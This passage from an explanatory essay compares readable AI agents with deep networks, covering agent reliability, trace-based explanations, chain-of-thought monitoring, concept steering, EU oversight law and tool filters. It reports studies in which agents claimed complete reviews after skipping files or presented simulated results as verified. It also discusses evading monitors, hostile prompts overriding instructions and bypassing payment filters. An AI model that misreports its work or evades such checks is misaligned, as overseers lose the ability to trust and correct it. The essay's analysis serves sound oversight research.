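| What a person can read | Prototypes behind each token's score, with similar training passages | The steps of a circuit for one simple behaviour |
| What stays opaque | The backbone and the residual | Most of the model outside the circuits people have studied |
| Size so far | 1.6 billion parameters | Tens of millions of nonzero weights |
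| Cost compared with an ordinary model | 1.7% more parameters at the largest size and up to 2.4 points lower accuracy | 100 to 1,000 times the compute |

PRISM is the more practical design today, because its readable layer applies to every prediction and adds little overhead to training. Developers can also suppress a prototype to make the text it supports less likely. But like Steerling's concepts, its prototypes couldn't show whether the refund agent had misread the delivery date.

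A sparse transformer could in principle contain a readable circuit that compares 12 days with the 30-day limit, much as the bracket circuit applies a threshold. Someone would have to find the comparison circuit and interpret it, which might take a day or more. The model would also have to understand the customer's message, and most of OpenAI's sparse models take at most 256 tokens of Python as input. None of these experiments tested whether PRISM or the sparse transformers can follow a user's instructions or call a tool.

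## Transparency and reliability over many steps

If each step of a task succeeds independently with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the run, then a run of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would complete the thirty-step kettle refund about 74% of the time and a 100-step task about 37% of the time. To complete 90% of 100-step tasks, it would need p ≈ 0.999, or about one mistake in 950 steps.

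On these assumptions, a small loss of accuracy in one component becomes a large loss over a run. For single predictions, many users would accept a readable model that is one percentage point less accurate than a network. But over 100 steps, a network that gets 99.9% of steps right succeeds about 90% of the time, while the readable model, at 98.9%, succeeds about 33% of the time.

Real agents don't follow this formula closely, and it has no established replacement. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists as an open problem whether any general theory can predict long-run reliability.

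### Errors that spread and errors that agents repair

The formula fails partly because errors can cause more errors. A language-model agent rereads its own earlier messages and may build on a mistake in them. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that failures resembled this pattern in roughly 20% of cases on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on the simulated shop WebShop and 48% on the household game ALFWorld. The figures are rough because deciding which steps were wrong took subjective judgment.

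The formula also treats every error as fatal, but many aren't. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) examined successful runs on 36 command-line tasks. In 39% to 44% of them, depending on how the agent was trained, the agent made an error and then repaired it.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple model to show how much recovering from errors matters. A run is either clean, contaminated by an uncorrected error, or failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q = 0.03, and a contaminated run returns to clean with probability r or fails for good with probability b = 0.05. After 100 steps, about 60% of runs are clean if r is 0.25, compared with only about 5% if r is 0.

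The improvement is so large because most errors no longer become fatal. The share that do is

b / (r + b) = 0.05 / 0.30 = 1/6

The rate of fatal errors therefore falls from 3% to about 0.5% per step, and the chance of completing 100 steps without one is about 61% (0.995^100). These probabilities are illustrative, but they show that an agent with 97% accurate steps and good recovery can beat one with 99% accurate steps and no recovery. A readable agent could make up for a less accurate component in the same way, if its transparency helped a person or another program catch errors early.

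Agents recover best from mistakes when they are alerted to them. In the survival game *ASIWorld* (2026), most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors but tended to lose track of details when no error message prompted them.

Wang and colleagues also had a language model, Anthropic's Claude, annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In the larger of two collections, the first error typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. Evidence of the error appeared before the final failure in 68 of the 95 runs, but agents acted on it in only seven. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error.

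That last result sounds worse than it is because the sample contains only failed runs and leaves out those that agents rescued. People also haven't checked the annotations yet. Still, the unused evidence suggests a monitor could help by comparing an agent's beliefs with what is already in its log.

Some errors, such as a double payment, can't always be undone. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark called LIMBO. In 56% to 74% of its episodes, frontier models repeated a write, such as a payment, that was still in progress or had been delivered twice. Attaching a unique key to every write, so that the service can recognise a repeat, cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. This protection works whether or not anyone can read the agent's policy.

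### How much there is to read

Steerling-8B uses up to 160 concepts for each token. If the kettle refund involves 10,000 tokens, its reader faces up to

160 × 10,000 = 1,600,000

concept contributions. At one second each, reading them would take about 440 hours, or eleven working weeks. Steerling's ranked totals for a passage are much shorter, but they don't preserve the order of events. A high total for "product damage" doesn't tell the reader whether the agent considered the damage before or after it decided to pay.

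A decision tree is far easier to read than a deep network. If a run has thirty actions and choosing each one takes fourteen yes-or-no questions, a person could check all 420 answers in an hour.

An agent's run can be hard to understand even when each step is readable. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Each turn of waiting makes sense if the agent believed it had asked Alex. To understand the failure, a reader has to find out where that belief came from, and an explanation of a single waiting turn wouldn't show this.

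A useful summary of a run would therefore have to preserve the connections between steps. For each fact that later actions relied on, it should give the source, the step at which the agent recorded it, and any evidence against it. It should also list changes to the outside world that the agent can't reverse. For the kettle, "12 days since delivery, from the courier's record at step 5, not rechecked" would be more useful than "within the returns period". Wang and colleagues warn that a summary can turn a stored fact from "not checked" into "verified".

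If a separate program writes the summary, the summary is a post-hoc explanation, even when every step comes from a glass-box model, and its accuracy needs a separate test. A developer could change the delivery date to one outside the returns period, rerun the later steps, and check whether the agent's actions change as the summary implies.

### Studies of explanations for agents

Feature attribution, a common way to explain single predictions, scores each input by how much it raised or lowered the output. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with reading an agent's execution trace, the log of its actions, tool calls and results.

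In one study, researchers used attributions to rank the words that mattered most to classifiers sorting job advertisements into IT and non-IT. When they slightly altered the data, the ranking changed less for a simple linear classifier (rank correlation of 0.86) than for a small neural network (0.61).

The team then studied two agents. One ran on OpenAI's o4-mini and handled 50 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, such as rebooking and cancelling flights. The other ran on GPT-4.1 and attempted 33 web tasks from AssistantBench. The team used GPT-5 to check each trace, without showing it the outcome, for six kinds of problem, including poor tool choices and failure to keep track of the task's state.

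In the airline tasks, state-tracking problems appeared in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Runs with such a problem succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without one. By contrast, incorrect tool calls were more common in successful runs (45%) than in failed ones (32%), possibly because agents could recover from them.

To compare the two methods directly, Chaduvula and colleagues trained a linear model to predict success from the six labels and applied attributions to it. The attributions identified state tracking as one of the three most important factors, but couldn't show where any particular run went wrong. The researchers conclude that agents need explanations based on traces, with attributions as a supplement.

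The comparison was bound to favour traces, though, because reducing a run to six yes-or-no labels removes the order of events, so no method applied to those labels could find the faulty step. The airline sample is also small, and its reported results are slightly inconsistent. The percentages imply 31 successes and 19 failures, but the paper's summary gives 28 and 22. Other researchers later found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the benchmark may have marked some correct runs as failures.

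Zhu and colleagues argue more generally, without experiments, that explanations of an agent's individual steps can't simply be added together to find the cause of a failure. Suppose an agent misreads an image, which limits its reasoning two steps later, leads it to choose the wrong tool two steps after that, and causes a failure seven steps after the misreading. A map of important pixels explains the image reading, and a log records the tool call, but the two explanations have no common unit.

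They also argue that SHAP, a popular attribution method, doesn't suit agents made of several components. SHAP estimates each component's contribution by measuring how well the system performs with different subsets of its components. But an agent without perception can't do the task, so many of these subsets are meaningless.

The problem of common units is smaller for a readable agent. If perception produces named variables and a decision tree acts on them, a reader can follow "crack in body" from the photograph to the payment. The delay between a mistake and its consequences is still a problem, because the tree at step 24 won't show why a variable got the wrong value at step 5.

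In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) looked at the paths an agent could have taken, which a trace leaves out. In their example, a teacher asks an agent for the price of a school trip to an aquarium. The agent assumes that all the pupils live in the state and finds the correct price for residents. Checking its steps against the website would reveal no mistake, but the price is wrong for this class.

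In their study, 48 people each judged two data-analysis questions, such as whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs. They saw a single analysis for one question, and three or nine analyses based on different but defensible choices for the other. The team measured how far people moved from their initial estimate towards an extreme result, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely). On average, people moved 0.28 less when they saw several analyses.

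People took about 138 seconds longer when shown several analyses and found the task more demanding. Showing nine analyses instead of three helped further, but by a smaller amount. Without such a display, people rarely thought of alternatives. When the team asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 people suggested a specific change to the analysis.

The single analysis always gave the lowest or highest of the available results, so the study measures how alternatives help when the agent's answer is unusual. The benefit would probably be smaller for typical answers. The alternatives also came from human experts, so they show what the agent could have done but not why it chose the analysis it did.

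With a decision tree, a reader can easily find some alternative actions by changing one answer and following the other branch. Predicting what would happen after that action is harder. If the refund agent had asked for a second photograph, for example, the rest of the run would have depended on how the customer responded.

### The evidence a fair comparison needs

METR's horizons measure how an agent's success falls as tasks get longer, but not whether it would succeed again on the same task or how much damage its failures cause. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) proposed twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 165 GAIA tasks and the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that passed the later checks.

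Consistency requires repeated runs of the same task. The usual measure is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent runs. If it succeeds on task t with probability pₜ, and there are T tasks, then

pass^k = (p₁ᵏ + p₂ᵏ + … + p_Tᵏ) / T

The two agents described earlier both score 50%. The one that always completes the same half of its tasks has a pass^6 of 0.50, while the erratic one has a pass^6 of 1/64, or about 0.02. The similarly named pass@k requires only one success in k runs, so it can make an erratic agent look excellent. The erratic agent's pass@6 is 63/64, or about 0.98.

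To measure consistency separately from success, Rabanser and colleagues also ran each task five times, calculated the observed success rate p̂, and averaged (2p̂ − 1)² over the tasks. The result is 1 when an agent always succeeds or always fails at each task, and near 0 when it succeeds on about half the runs of each task. Because an agent that fails every run also scores 1, the measure has to be reported alongside accuracy.

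The table lists the evidence needed to compare a readable agent with a network. The middle column describes the tests by Rabanser and colleagues, and the last column gives examples from studies of readable policies.

| Evidence | Language-model agents | Readable agents |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Five runs per task; low consistency in all models | Kohler and colleagues ran policies on 100 new episodes; Lou and colleagues ran programs 20 times per game |
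| Reworded instructions | Five rewordings per task; large differences between models | These policies take no written instructions |
| Faulty or changed tools | Injected errors and changed data formats; most models coped well | Delfosse and colleagues removed 5% of object detections |
| Unfamiliar environments | Changed formats only | Rajabpour and colleagues used new racetracks and larger grids |
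| Calibrated confidence | Agents rated their own confidence; calibration improved in recent models | Not tested in these studies |
| Severity of failures | A language model judged rule violations; newer models had fewer | Farooq and Iqbal calculated collision risks for drones |

The readable agents in the last column are all different, and none was run on every test. Most played games or controlled simulated machines, so their results can't be compared directly with those of a customer-service agent.

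Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, even though accuracy rose considerably. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to attempt a task. Readable agents may therefore be able to compete on reliability, since a fixed tree always takes the same action in the same state. The tree's results can still vary when customers and tools behave differently.

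The newest models in the study include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which are older than GPT-6 Astra. The team also used only one harness per benchmark, and a better one might have changed the results.

Confidence is useful only if it distinguishes likely successes from likely failures. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but a manager couldn't use its reports to decide which runs to check. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents had generally become better at making this distinction on τ-bench but not on GAIA. An explainable boosting machine can give a probability for its own decision, such as whether a claim is fraudulent, but that isn't the probability that the whole refund will go well.

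Severity is hard to reduce to one number. Rabanser and colleagues calculate a score as 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. An agent that commits a minor violation (severity 0.25) in 10% of runs scores 0.975, the same as one that commits a severe violation (severity 1) in 2.5% of runs, though the difference would matter to a shop using the agent. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic, and adds recoverability and governability to the properties to measure. On τ-bench, the most common violation was an incorrect charge or refund. Five runs per task are also too few to reveal rare failures, such as those caused by the missing rule in Aguilar Martín's board game.

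A fair comparison should also count the human work each agent needs. Wang and colleagues cite a study of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A readable agent could be worth using despite slightly lower accuracy if it needed less human work, but someone would have to measure the difference.

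### Written reasoning as a form of transparency

Language-model agents already offer a kind of transparency, because many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before acting. Developers can log these steps alongside the tool calls. A person could read a 10,000-token log, or about 7,500 words, in under an hour, although the written reasoning may not reflect how the model actually chose its actions.

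Researchers therefore distinguish between faithfulness and monitorability. Reasoning is monitorable if a reader can use it to detect behaviour that matters, such as an attempt to skip a check. If the refund agent writes "I'll skip the photograph to save time", a monitor can stop the agent, even if saving time wasn't the real cause. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) calls for separate evidence on each property.

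A common test of faithfulness adds a hint to the prompt, checks whether it changes the model's answer, and then looks for the hint in the written reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) indicates that the result depends on how the model receives the hint. A developer who tests hints in a customer's message therefore shouldn't assume that the agent's reasoning will mention hints in a tool's output just as reliably.

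What agents write can also conflict with what they do. Of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, Claude labelled 43 as having a mismatch between reasoning and action. In one, an agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the results as verified. The team also cites a 2026 study in which coding agents skipped files they had been asked to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agents claimed a complete review or did not mention the skipped files.

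The main finding of *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* gives some reason for optimism, because a model that needs to write down its steps to solve a problem has less opportunity to hide them. But this protection would be weaker if the model could handle a refund without written steps, and new designs may reduce it further. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites a Fortune report from September in which safety experts warned that the design of OpenAI's Astra could make future agents harder to monitor.

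Written reasoning therefore helps find problems, but a record with no visible problems is weak evidence that none exist. Chaduvula and colleagues recommend linking each stated intention to the action that followed and its result. This would expose an agent that claims to have checked the payment status without making the call, though it wouldn't show why the agent made the claim.

### What EU law requires

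The European Union's AI Act imposes transparency and oversight duties on high-risk systems, which include many used in recruitment, credit scoring and education. These duties would probably apply to an agent that decides who gets a loan, but not to an ordinary refund agent.

Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough that the organisations using it can interpret its output and use that output appropriately. The system's instructions must describe its accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks and, where applicable, any technical features that help to explain its output.

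Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice unexpected behaviour, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be aware that people tend to rely too much on automated systems.

These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July moved the dates for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

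Both articles describe what people must be able to do with a system, and neither requires a glass box. Article 14 mentions the use of available interpretation tools, which could include post-hoc explanations. A provider could try to comply with a deep network by combining logs, reliability tests, approval steps and a way to stop the agent. A glass-box rule would make it easier to show how the system reached a decision, but the provider would still have to show that people can oversee the whole run.

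That may be difficult with either kind of agent. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. In another study they cite, 36 people supervising a coding agent felt confident but missed defects that produced no error message. They had run general checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a specific fault.

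## From explaining a decision to controlling behaviour

A shop that runs a refund agent may want to explain why the agent paid a claim, predict what it will do with the next one, change what it does, or guarantee that it never exceeds some limit. Madsen and colleagues argue that the concept layer that explains Steerling-8B's output also lets people intervene on it. But explaining, predicting, changing and guaranteeing behaviour are separate abilities, and a model that allows one doesn't necessarily allow the next.

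An explanation of one output may not predict another. Steerling's concept layer can show why "cracked" scored higher than "fine" in one sentence. To predict the model's answer to the next customer's message, a reader would need new concept activations, which only the backbone can compute. Running the backbone also produces the answer, so the reader can't use the activations to predict it in advance.

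Correctly predicting a model's behaviour may not show how to change it. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI predicted from a circuit that their model would miscount brackets in long lists. Moving the circuit's threshold wouldn't fix this, because a nested list of 40 tokens can have a lower average than a flat list of 10.

Changing a model's behaviour doesn't guarantee a limit on it either. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports that controlling Steerling's concepts cut the rate of harmful replies to test prompts from 80% to 29%. Formal verification can guarantee a limit, but so far only for small policies in environments with known rules.

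### Editing one term of a sum

Each active concept in Steerling adds one term to a token's score. If a person changes the activation of concept i by Δ and leaves everything else alone, the score of token y changes by

Δ × (Kᵢ·W_y)

where Kᵢ is the concept's list of numbers and W_y is the token's list of weights. In the earlier kettle example, "product damage" had an activation of 0.6. Raising it to 0.9 adds 0.6 to the score for "cracked" and 0.3 to the score for "fine". The lead of "cracked" grows from 1.0 to 1.3, and its probability rises from 0.73 to 0.79.

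Madsen and colleagues require this kind of accuracy in their definition of an interpretable model. The change an explanation predicts must match the model's actual change within a stated tolerance. For a direct edit to the concept layer, the tolerance can be zero.

The calculation is exact only for the next token's score. Once the model writes a different word, the backbone processes a different text, so every activation and the leftover can change. Steerling also fills in its 64 blanks in order of confidence, so an edit can change which blank it fills next as well as which word it puts there. In an agent, the new text may lead to a different tool call and then a different reply from the customer, which nobody can calculate from the concept layer.

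The steering that the team tested also isn't a pure edit to one term. It scales the concept's list to length 1, which gives a direction e, and adds a multiple of this to the hidden state at every blank position:

h ← h + γe

It does this in every backbone layer from a chosen one onwards. Each later layer transforms its input, so the addition can also alter other concepts and the leftover. The team sets the strength γ separately for each concept, so that the largest direct effect on any token's score equals a fixed target. If one unit of a direction raises the score of the token it affects most by 0.5 and the target is 10, γ is 20. This makes the direct effects comparable, but it doesn't control how later layers transform the addition.

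Suppressing a concept adds another complication. A concept lowers the scores of some tokens, so subtracting its whole contribution raises those tokens. With a concept for academic and commercial publishing, plain subtraction promoted unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". The team therefore subtracts only from tokens that the concept favours:

score of y ← score of y − s × max(0, e·W_y)

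Here s is the strength of the suppression. The team combines this with a negative γ in the backbone.

### Steerling's scores against prompting

To measure steering, Madsen and colleagues adapted the method of *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering language models. Steerling continued a fixed prompt for 128 tokens, and the language model Mistral gave the continuation two scores from 0 to 2. A concept score of 0 means that the target concept is absent, 1 that it is weak or indirect, and 2 that it is clearly present. The quality score runs from incoherent text at 0 to fluent text at 2. The team averaged each score over 72 random concepts and combined the averages with a harmonic mean:

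2 / (1/concept + 1/quality)

This is low if either score is low. The table shows results before and after mid-training, the final 150-billion-token stage of Steerling's base training.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, before mid-training | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Prompting, before mid-training | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering, before mid-training | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
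| Steering, after mid-training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

After mid-training, the steered text typically expressed the concept slightly more than weakly, and was understandable but had noticeable faults. Prompting, which here meant putting the concept's name and description before the prompt, expressed the concept less strongly but produced much better text. Prompting's combined score before mid-training was slightly higher than steering's score afterwards. The comparison probably favours steering, because the team didn't report a prompting score for the mid-trained model.

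The combined score also hides uneven results. Suppose one text scores 2 for concept and 0 for quality, and another scores 0 for concept and 2 for quality. The average concept and quality scores are both 1, so their harmonic mean is 1, although neither text is useful. When the team calculated the harmonic mean for each text first and then averaged the results, the score after mid-training was 0.963.

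In four short phases of mid-training, the team trained the model to respond to steering. They added concept directions to its hidden state and rewarded it for activating the right concept and writing words typical of it. In a shorter test, these phases raised quality from 0.989 to 1.139 and had almost no effect on general benchmarks. They raised the concept score only from 1.208 to 1.244, so most of the gain in concept score over the earlier model came from the rest of the training.

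An earlier company test gave a different balance between concept and quality scores. Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, used 100 concepts with 20 prompts each and reported a concept score of 0.783 and a quality score of 1.371, for a harmonic mean of 0.997. Without steering, the quality score was 1.633. The tests used different prompts and concepts, so comparing their scores doesn't show how much steering improved.

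Steerling's scores also cannot be compared with published AxBench results for other methods. The original benchmark takes the harmonic mean of three scores, and Steerling's version leaves out the one for following instructions, which is the ability an agent needs most. A steered model could ignore a request to look up an order and still get full marks in Steerling's version for writing fluently about product damage.

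Nguyen argues that prompts are unreliable because hostile inputs can override them, and that prompting doesn't reveal which internal mechanism produced the result. The first point matters for a refund agent, since a customer's message can contain instructions that conflict with the shop's. This is a reason to test steering and prompting on the same hostile messages, since the scores above come from ordinary prompts. Prompting also remains a common standard for steering methods. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), for example, proposes changing a model's activations to imitate the effect of a prompt.

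### Suppressing unwanted behaviour

Guide Labs tested Steerling on harmful requests about weapons, chemical agents, self-harm and manipulation, taken from the public dataset WildGuard. The company used two kinds of concept control. One suppresses the concepts that were active in a harmful reply. The other copies the concept activations of a chosen reply, such as "I cannot help with that", and imposes them on the model's response to the harmful prompt.

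The resulting 29% rate of harmful replies was lower than that of a LLaMA-8B base model that Guide Labs had trained further on 10,000 corrective examples. The base models differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of concept control. The company also gives no figure for harmless requests, which a copied refusal could easily block too unless another component controls when it is applied.

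A rate of 29% also offers little protection against a persistent user. If every harmful request had an independent 29% chance of success, someone who tried ten of them would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.71¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

PRISM lets Ley and colleagues make a more direct edit by removing a prototype's contribution to the token scores while holding the residual fixed. They report that suppressing selected prototypes removed unwanted behaviours without further training or measurable loss of text quality. They also report that a linear controller that adjusts the prototypes' contributions can raise accuracy on downstream tasks by roughly three points. An ordinary model might also gain from similar adjustment, so this improvement alone doesn't measure the advantage of prototypes.

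PRISM's design suggests that suppressing a prototype could have side effects. A prototype favours the same tokens wherever it is active, so suppressing the "year numbers" prototype to prevent one false date would also weaken support for correct dates. A general measure of text quality might barely change, because most sentences contain no dates. Suppression can also raise the scores of tokens that the prototype was lowering, as happened with Steerling's publishing concept.

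Removing one prototype may also fail to suppress unwanted text because other prototypes could still favour it. In the TinyStories example about a broken thing, two prototypes favoured "help", so removing one would leave the other. A convincing test of suppression would therefore include rewordings of the original prompt, harmless prompts that activate the same prototype, and outputs long enough for the behaviour to return.

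### Do the labelled concepts drive the model's choices?

A reader of the Guide Labs announcement raised a more basic objection on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the forum LessWrong. The reader argued that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if those concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The reader compared this to "the most forbidden technique", a nickname for training a model on the results of the tool used to inspect it.

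Madsen and colleagues don't address the post directly, but their definition of interpretability can be used to answer it. The definition requires the named variables to be part of the computation that produces the output. Steerling's concepts meet this condition, as the edit to "product damage" showed.

They treat the accuracy of a concept's name as a separate question. If a "sports" concept also carried hidden information about gender, that would be leakage, but the calculated effect of editing the concept would still be correct. Their main safeguard against leakage was training with the true labels.

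This answers the claim that the concepts have no effect at all, but not a stronger version of the objection. The parts of Steerling's hidden state always add up to the original, whatever directions the concepts have. If we replaced the list for "product damage" in the kettle example, (2, 0), with an arbitrary one, (−1, 3), the concept would contribute (−0.6, 1.8) instead of (1.2, 0) at the same activation of 0.6. The leftover would change from (0.2, 0.3) to (2.0, −1.5). The total would still be (3, 1), so the new split would be as exact as the old one and every token would keep its score.

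So exact addition can't show that the backbone based its decision on product damage. It may have used something else, while the named concept only recorded the topic. Dropping parts of the leftover during training makes this less likely, but the model could still rely on its unnamed concepts.

Steerling's steering scores show that a concept can drive the text when someone adds its direction, but not that it does so the rest of the time. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that steering is a causal experiment, so it confirms a feature's label if the output changes as the label predicts. That is reasonable for a feature that nobody trained to respond to steering, but Steerling's mid-training rewarded the model for responding to added concept directions.

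An experiment along these lines could decide the question:

1. Train two models in the same way, except that one gets concept labels shuffled at random between passages. Leave out the steering practice for both.
2. Write pairs of prompts that differ in one fact that a concept names and that should change the decision, such as a cracked kettle and an intact one.
3. Run the "cracked" prompt with the named concept set to its value from the "intact" prompt, and see whether the decision changes from "refund" to "refuse".
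4. Run the "cracked" prompt again. This time keep its named concept, but take the unknown concepts and the leftover from the "intact" prompt.

If the named concepts drive the decision, it should change in the third step and stay the same in the fourth. The correctly labelled model should also show this pattern far more often than the one with shuffled labels. If decisions in both models depend on the unnamed parts, the labels mostly don't describe what drives them. The prompts would have to be simple enough for small models to answer correctly, but a clear result would be more useful than another steering score.

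### Finding information and knowing where to intervene

Suppose one number in a model's hidden state records whether a customer wrote in capital letters, and the rest of the model gives that number a weight of zero. A probe, a small classifier that reads hidden states, could detect capital letters perfectly, but changing the number would have no effect on the output.

Research on editing facts found a similar gap. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used interventions on a GPT model to trace where it stored facts, such as the city where the Space Needle stands, and then edited the weights there to change its answer. The edits often worked, but in 2023 Hase and colleagues found that edits could work just as well in other layers, and that the tracing results were almost no help in choosing the best layer to edit.

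Recent work has found the same gap with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that split a trained model's hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) gives each feature an input score, for how well it reflects patterns in the text the model reads, and an output score, for its effect on what the model writes. Features with high output scores steered the text in meaningful ways, but those with high input scores and low output scores had no visible effect on it.

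This may help explain a disagreement over how useful such features are. The main finding of *AxBench* was that even simple baselines steered models better than sparse autoencoders, but *Steering LLMs?* reports that sparse autoencoders can outperform those baselines. Such results depend on how researchers choose the features, and choosing them only by what they detect can easily produce a poor steering method.

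Madsen and colleagues cite another 2026 result, in which random versions of sparse autoencoders matched fully trained ones on tests of detecting information and of editing a model's behaviour. A good score on those tests therefore doesn't show that training found the variables the model uses.

Steerling had the same problem before mid-training, even though its concepts are part of its design. Roughly a third of the tested concepts, mostly less frequent ones, never activated at any steering strength. The layer uses one set of weights to detect a concept and a separate list of numbers, the concept's direction, to represent it in the output. Adding that direction to the backbone doesn't necessarily make the layer detect the concept. The team attributes the failures to the model's training, which had never included added concept directions.

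*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 papers, treats locating a component and steering it as separate stages. It criticises earlier reviews for often failing to distinguish clearly between diagnosis and intervention.

Locating a fault can still be very helpful. Once the Pong agent's tree showed that the agent relied on the opponent's paddle, its designers could delete the opponent and retrain, because the opponent was a named input to everything the agent did next. In a backbone, the same information may reach the output by several routes, so an intervention on one route must be tested separately.

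### Limits that need no explanation

A developer can also control an agent without explaining its decisions. A filter between the refund agent and its tools can block any payment above £50 or to an account other than the customer's. The filter works whether the agent proposes a forbidden payment because of a misread date, a dishonest customer or an undiscovered fault. It works equally well for a decision tree and a deep network.

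The guarantee depends on the filter rather than the agent. Every payment must pass through the filter, because an agent that can also reach the bank through a web browser can bypass it. The filter must also classify actions correctly, and the checkers that Gemini wrote for text games sometimes let illegal moves through. A filter that relies on predicting what an action will do can fail as the board-game planner did when its apparently verified model lacked a rule.

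Even a perfect filter covers only what its rules describe, so a sequence of permitted actions can still do harm. An agent that can't pay more than £50 at once may make four payments of £50 for the same kettle. An agent may also look up one customer's address and email it to another customer, if the filter allows the lookup and checks only that the email's recipient is a customer.

A filter with a memory can catch both cases. It could add up the payments for an order and block any that would take the total above the purchase price, or block an email that contains details from someone else's account. But a person has to think of each rule in advance. With 20 permitted actions and 30 steps, there are 20³⁰, or about 10³⁹, possible sequences, too many to check one by one. Broader rules cover more sequences but also block more legitimate work. A ban on second payments, for instance, would stop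 the agent from correcting a refund that was too small.

Other harms involve no forbidden action. The agent can refuse a valid claim, leave a customer waiting or give false information in a polite email. A filter can prevent a double payment, but it can't make the agent pay someone who is owed money. To judge whether a refusal was right, the shop has to examine the evidence and the decision, so it still needs an explanation.

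Explanations also help people write better limits after something has gone wrong. Investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used records to reconstruct what the AI agents involved had done. The shop might discover the four £50 payments through a similar reconstruction of the refund agent's actions, and then add a limit on the total.

With a readable agent, the filter can limit payments according to the agent's stated findings as well as the amount. The shop could require a high score for "crack in body" before any payment for damage, and send other claims to a person. This rule would be only as reliable as the finding, though. If the score also carried information about the original box, the filter would enforce a condition that nobody had intended.
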